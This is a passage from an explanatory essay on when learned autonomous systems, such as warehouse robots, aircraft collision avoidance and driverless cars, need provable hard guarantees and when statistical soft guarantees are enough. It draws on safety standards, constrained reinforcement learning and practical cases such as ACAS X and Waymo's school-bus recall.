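| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 4 days |

The rates apply to aircraft functions. For software, authorities do not accept a measured failure rate in place of careful development. DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, has 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

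IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that operates continuously, SIL 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The limit is ten times lower at each further level, reaching 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4. The warehouse owner's limit for R1, a 1 per cent chance of a violation per year, is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That meets SIL 1, the least demanding level, and narrowly misses SIL 2. Even so, showing by testing that the system meets the owner's limit would take 298 years.

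For functions that a plant needs at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, IEC 61508 limits the chance of failure per demand instead. SIL 4 then requires less than one failure in 10,000 demands. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a neural network's average error rate in operation is the same quantity, so engineers can compare it with the standard's limit. But they must also consider how often demands occur. If every junction crossing counts as a demand and there are 50,000 crossings a day, a camera network that fails once in 10,000 demands misjudges five crossings a day.

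Car makers use ISO 26262, in which severity is only one of three ratings. Engineers rate the severity of the harm from 1 to 3, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault matters) from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means people can hardly prevent the harm. Leaving aside the classes for harmless cases, the standard's table gives the same results as adding the three numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 mean C, B and A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management.

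ISO 26262 does not cover warehouse robots, but its ratings are useful there too. Suppose a robot could kill a fitter at a junction (severity 3), and the fitter would have no time to jump aside (controllability 3). If fitters are near the junctions less than 1 per cent of the time, the exposure is 2 and the total is 8, which corresponds to level B. If they are there more than 10 per cent of the time, the exposure is 4, and the same robot with the same software corresponds to level D.

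Learning can change the exposure after the engineers have rated it. If the route policy learns to send robots down the aisle beside the workshop because it is fast, they will meet people there more often, and last year's grade may be too low. The engineers may not think to repeat the analysis, because no safety component has changed.

ISO 26262 also concerns malfunctions, but a camera network that misreads a dark scene may be working as its developers built it to. Bensalem and colleagues note that a separate standard, ISO 21448, addresses hazards caused by a function's inadequate performance or incomplete specification.

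### What regulators accept for learned components

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends both car standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which may later become a full standard. Developers derive the learned component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, specify what data they need, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. They choose the measures and thresholds for their own case, so a soft guarantee can be part of the argument, but the document does not specify how strong that guarantee must be. Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that standards offered only high-level principles and left the concrete methods to interpretation, and ISO/PAS 8800 only partly fixes this problem.

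Aviation authorities draw a clearer line. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not at first accept learned components at levels A and B, and it will accept only supervised learning that ends before the system goes into service. Developers can't get a lower level by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system. The reasons given are limited operating experience and a lack of accepted methods. The line between levels B and C is also roughly where testing becomes impractical, since the fleet in the table could show the rate for level C in a year but would need a century for level B.

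Below that line, EASA asks in its guidance for several kinds of evidence, including a numerical bound on how much worse a network may perform on new data than in development. This bound is a soft guarantee of the form "error at most e with confidence 1 − d". Developers must also test the network on independent data from the conditions of use, record where the training data came from, and show that the network behaves the same after transfer to the aircraft's computer. Some of this evidence replaces test coverage, which means little for a neural network because a single input activates the whole network to some degree.

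The FAA, the American authority, has considered applications one at a time. Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, to replace a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins submitted a description of the network, its training data, its operational domain and its test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The FAA made no concessions for the network being only one component. The network is an easy case under the recovery test, because a poor recommendation wastes some fuel unless the pilot rejects it.

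In late 2026, most of the general rules are still drafts:

- EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The period for comments ended in March 2026. In September, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), the agency's responses were still pending and a second proposal was to follow.
- EASA's existing guidance covers AI that assists people and, since its second issue, AI that EASA describes as taking decisions under human oversight. EASA invited comments on a third issue until 12 August 2026.
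- ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and American standard for developing learned components in aviation, went out for public comment in August 2025, as announced in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the responsible committee, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

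According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition of ED-324/ARP6983 is to cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The FAA worries that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network. It would prefer to judge the finished network by measures such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes and the range of inputs its data cover. This concern is reasonable, because a flawless process can produce a poor network. But the process matters too, since a network can score well on data that its developers collected carelessly.

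None of these documents would yet help with a warehouse route policy that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). EUROCAE plans a separate report, targeted for June 2027, on what its standard lacks for this kind of learning.

### Learning from hard and soft requirements together

The warehouse has both kinds of requirement, and the route policy has to respect all of them at once. If the policy is chosen by giving each violation a penalty and minimising the expected total, no finite penalty rules out trading a small risk of collision for a shorter delay. Suppose the engineers set the penalty for a collision equal to a million minutes of delay. A route with a one-in-a-million risk of collision then adds one minute to the expected total, so the policy will take it whenever it saves two minutes. A higher penalty makes such trades rarer.

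Constrained optimisation fixes the tolerable rate instead of the price. With T for the delivery time, the task might be to

minimise E[T] subject to Pr(an order takes over an hour) ≤ 0.01.

Suppose policy A has a mean of six minutes, with 3 per cent of orders late, and policy B has a mean of nine minutes, with 0.5 per cent late. A learning algorithm can handle the limit by minimising

E[T] + λ × (percentage of late orders),

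where λ is a price that the algorithm adjusts itself. It raises λ while too many orders are late and lowers λ when there is room to spare. A costs 6 + 3λ and B costs 9 + 0.5λ, so A wins while λ is below 1.2 and B wins above it. With only these two policies to choose from, the best solution is to use A on one day in five. Exactly 1 per cent of orders are then late, and the mean is 8.4 minutes.

The solution uses the whole allowance. B alone would have kept late orders at 0.5 per cent, but the optimiser does not stay below the limit if doing so takes longer. An owner who sets 1 per cent as a generous upper bound should therefore expect about 1 per cent of orders to be late.

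Wirsing and Belzner (2023), in *Towards Systematically Engineering Autonomous Systems using Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe PSyCo, a method that combines this kind of optimisation with statistical checks. They call goals to optimise "soft" and safety goals "hard". Where chance plays a role, however, they replace "always" with a required probability and confidence, so their hard goals give soft guarantees in the sense used here.

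In their example, an agent has to follow a randomly moving particle as closely as possible without coming too near. The hard goal is to keep the minimum distance throughout an episode with a probability of at least 0.85, and the agent needs a confidence of 0.98 that it meets this goal. PSyCo proceeds as follows:

1. It counts the violations in each episode as a cost and subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward for staying close.
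2. It estimates from the episodes so far how confident it can be that the policy meets the required probability. If every probability seemed equally plausible at the start, 24 episodes without a violation would be enough for 0.98.
3. If the confidence is too low, it gives more weight to the cost. If the confidence is high enough, it gives more weight to the reward.
4. After every 1,000 training episodes, a separate check runs the current policy for up to 1,000 further episodes.

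After 60,000 training episodes, just over 85% of episodes had no violation, so this policy also had violations in almost as many episodes as it was allowed. Wirsing and Belzner state that the method does not ensure safety during learning, and their example has only one agent. They recommend this way of combining reward and cost only if the agent may take unsafe actions in training. Otherwise, they recommend shields or methods that restrict exploration. For R1, the shield would first remove forbidden moves, and the optimiser would choose among the rest.

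Ranked rules are a third option. In the "rulebooks" that Censi and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars in 2019, each rule scores how badly a planned path violates it, and some rules rank above others. The car compares paths by the higher rules first and uses a lower rule only to choose between paths that score equally on the rules above it. If avoiding collisions ranks above saving time, the car never accepts a worse collision score for a faster trip. Designers can leave two rules unranked relative to each other if they have no reason to put either first.

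A robot that strictly ranks its rules, with minimising the probability of a collision at the top, would rarely move, because standing still is almost always slightly safer than driving, even if only by one in a trillion. Engineers can avoid this by treating all paths with a collision probability below some limit, such as 10⁻¹⁰, as equally safe, but that limit is again a tolerable rate that somebody has to justify. A top rule about something the robot can check exactly, such as whether it has a reservation, doesn't have this problem.

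An exact rule must also be correct. In another example from Wirsing and Belzner, a rescue robot carries victims to an ambulance and must extinguish any fire next to it. The formal version of this constraint requires the robot to "ignite" the fire. This is presumably a slip that any reader will notice, but a verifier using the constraint as written would prove that the robot ignites fires instead of extinguishing them.

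### Three cases from practice

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of an imminent collision with another aircraft and tell them to climb or descend. Its designers computed the rules for when to warn rather than writing them by hand. They built a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave, assigned penalties to near-collisions and to warnings, and found the advice with the lowest expected penalty for each situation. The aircraft carries the results in a large table. The ACAS Xu networks from the verification contest were an attempt to compress such a table.

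Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1 and a warning carries a penalty of 0.001. If a warning would reduce the risk of a near-collision from 0.0015 to 0.0001, the expected penalty falls from 0.0015 to 0.0011, so the system warns the pilot. If the risk without a warning is only 0.0008, the system gives no warning, even though one would make the flight safer. The system is designed this way because pilots who receive many needless warnings may stop obeying them.

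Such a trade is easier to accept when the system is an additional layer of protection rather than the only one, even if a failure could mean a mid-air collision. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and ACAS X intervenes only when they have failed. Its designers also kept a conventional rule for when two aircraft choose the same direction at the same moment. The aircraft follow a fixed order of precedence based on their transponder addresses, much as the robots in the hand-written contract gave way to those with higher numbers.

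Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues later verified part of the system in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). For each kind of advice, they proved from which positions a pilot who follows it will stay clear of the other aircraft, given assumptions about how the pilot reacts and how the aircraft move. They then compared these results with the advice in a version of the actual system and found conflicts that an average over the model's encounters had not revealed. The proof supplemented the optimisation by showing the designers which cases to examine.

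Jiang, Wang and colleagues, in *Deploying Ten Thousand Robots* (2024), trained a neural network to route warehouse robots by imitating a slower conventional planner. In simulations with up to 10,000 robots, throughput was on average 16 per cent higher than with the best conventional method they compared. They also tested the network in a mock warehouse with ten real robots and 100 virtual ones.

A conventional procedure prevents collisions in this system by checking the network's proposals at every step. The robots choose their next cells in order of priority. If a robot chooses a cell occupied by a lower-priority robot, the lower-priority robot has to move away. If it can't, the first robot tries its next choice, and it can always stay where it is. The procedure never sends two robots into one cell, whatever the network proposes. This is a hard guarantee for R1 as long as the robots move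 from cell to cell in step. On a real floor, where one robot may lag behind, they also need something like the reservations in R4.

The same design weakens R2. In the original procedure, each robot prefers cells closer to its destination and gains priority while it waits. A proof shows that, on suitable maps, every robot eventually arrives. When a network chooses the preferences instead, it may send even the highest-priority robot the wrong way, so this proof no longer applies. The designers gave up a hard guarantee of R2 for faster deliveries on average, which is worthwhile if the owner can rescue the occasional robot that fails to arrive.

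A soft guarantee was not enough when Waymo's driverless cars had to stop for school buses. American drivers have to stop when a school bus displays its flashing red lights and stop sign, because children may be crossing. By December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported that Waymo's cars had passed such a bus 19 times that school year. Once, a pupil was still in the road. Several of the incidents happened after Waymo had updated its software to correct the problem. Nobody was injured, but Waymo recalled the software of about 3,000 cars.

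This is consistent with Waymo's record of causing far fewer injuries than human drivers, because passing a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds no injuries, and such encounters are a tiny share of all miles. The record was a sound guarantee about average harm, but parents and regulators wanted a guarantee that the cars would follow a specific rule. The cars share their software, so the fault could recur wherever a similar bus stopped. As with the platoon, a proof about the car's decisions would not cover its perception, so engineers would need to test it with many buses in many kinds of light, not just drive more miles.

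### Verdicts for the warehouse

The table applies the five tests to the warehouse. R2 has the one-hour deadline suggested earlier.

| Requirement | Severity | Recovery | Testability | Exploitation | Dependence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: one robot per junction | Damage, perhaps injury | None after entry | 298 years | Possible in a shared yard | R2 and R3 assume working robots | Hard |
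| R2: every order within an hour | Usually a late parcel | A timer can reassign the order | Days or weeks | Possible in a shared yard | None | Soft |
| R3: mean under ten minutes | Higher costs | Correction the next day | One day | Possible in a shared yard | None | Soft |
| R4: reservation before entry | None by itself | Only with barriers | Depends on the limit | Possible for robots that push in | R1, unless there are barriers | Hard without barriers, soft with them |

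For R1, a "hard" guarantee is a proof that assumes the floor plates, barriers and brakes work. These devices are simple and have known failure rates, which are the kind of evidence IEC 61508 was written for.

The verdict on R1 would change if collisions were less severe. Suppose nobody can enter the hall while the robots are moving, and a collision at walking speed costs 500 euros in repairs. At one violation per million crossings, the owner would pay for about 18 collisions a year, or 9,000 euros. That may be less than the price of plates and barriers at every junction, and the engineers could confirm the rate in about 60 days. A soft guarantee of R1 would then be a sensible business decision, but only while people stayed out of the hall, so the door locks would need a hard guarantee instead.

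R2 tolerates a soft guarantee because a late parcel is seldom a disaster and a hand-written queue can take over neglected orders. If the robots deliver 2,500 orders a day, it takes little more than a day to make 2,995 deliveries. If none of them is late, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that at most one order in a thousand is late. They should still measure for several weeks, because late orders tend to come in groups. A soft guarantee is enough for a single order, but one deadlock can hold up the whole hall, so it is worth proving that the robots cannot block each other forever. If the parcels contained urgently needed medicines, delays would be more serious and a soft guarantee might not be enough.

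R3 concerns average delivery time, so it doesn't call for a proof about every run. The owner can calculate each day's mean exactly from the log. One day is also enough for a good estimate of the expected value, because the mean of 2,500 independent deliveries with a standard deviation of five minutes has a standard error of 0.1 minutes. Another company's robots may exploit the owner's in the shared loading yard, so the owner should also compare delivery times with and without the other company's robots nearby.

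R4 needs a hard guarantee in the original design, although it looks like the most harmless requirement to break. A robot that enters an empty junction without a reservation hurts nobody, but the proof of R1 assumes R4, so one exception removes the protection against collisions. With barriers in place, R1 no longer depends on reservations, and the owner can monitor R4 and enforce it loosely as a rule for orderly traffic. Relaxing R4 would gain little, however, because the controller that grants reservations is hand-written and already verified.

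### A licence to skip the proof?

Critics of soft guarantees can object that engineers who are allowed to choose the weaker kind will usually find a reason to do so. Proofs are expensive, and the company that saves money by skipping them also answers the five questions. It can call a collision minor, assume that people never enter the hall, or count a distracted operator as a means of recovery. Mascardi and colleagues observed that software engineers already consider the theoretical approach too complex, so they concentrate on good practices and tools and hope these lead to good products. People may then read more certainty into the word "guarantee" than a few weeks of test results can support.

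The optimisation examples strengthen the objection. A learning system violates a requirement as often as its designers allow, so a limit chosen for convenience becomes the actual violation rate.

The usual argument for accepting soft guarantees is that requiring proof everywhere would leave useful systems unbuilt. Nobody can prove that a camera network recognises every robot, because nobody can define "every image of a robot". Bezzecchi and colleagues hope for learned systems that find casualties in poor visibility or warn helicopter crews of obstacles. They work for manufacturers who would sell such systems, but the benefit would be real. If a rescue crew would otherwise search with the naked eye, a detector that misses one casualty in twenty may save lives, provided the crew also keeps looking.

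This reply works only where no provable alternative exists, or where the learned component adds to an existing protection. It is a good argument for the casualty detector and ACAS X, but not for omitting floor plates to save money at a junction that people cross.

Engineers can make soft guarantees harder to abuse by treating a hard guarantee as the default and requiring written reasons for any exception. Those reasons should include the tolerable violation rate, set before testing begins, and be reviewed by somebody who does not benefit from the decision. The exception should expire when conditions change. For example, if the owner accepts collisions because nobody works in the hall, the robots should stop when a shift of fitters arrives and stay stopped until somebody has answered the five questions again.
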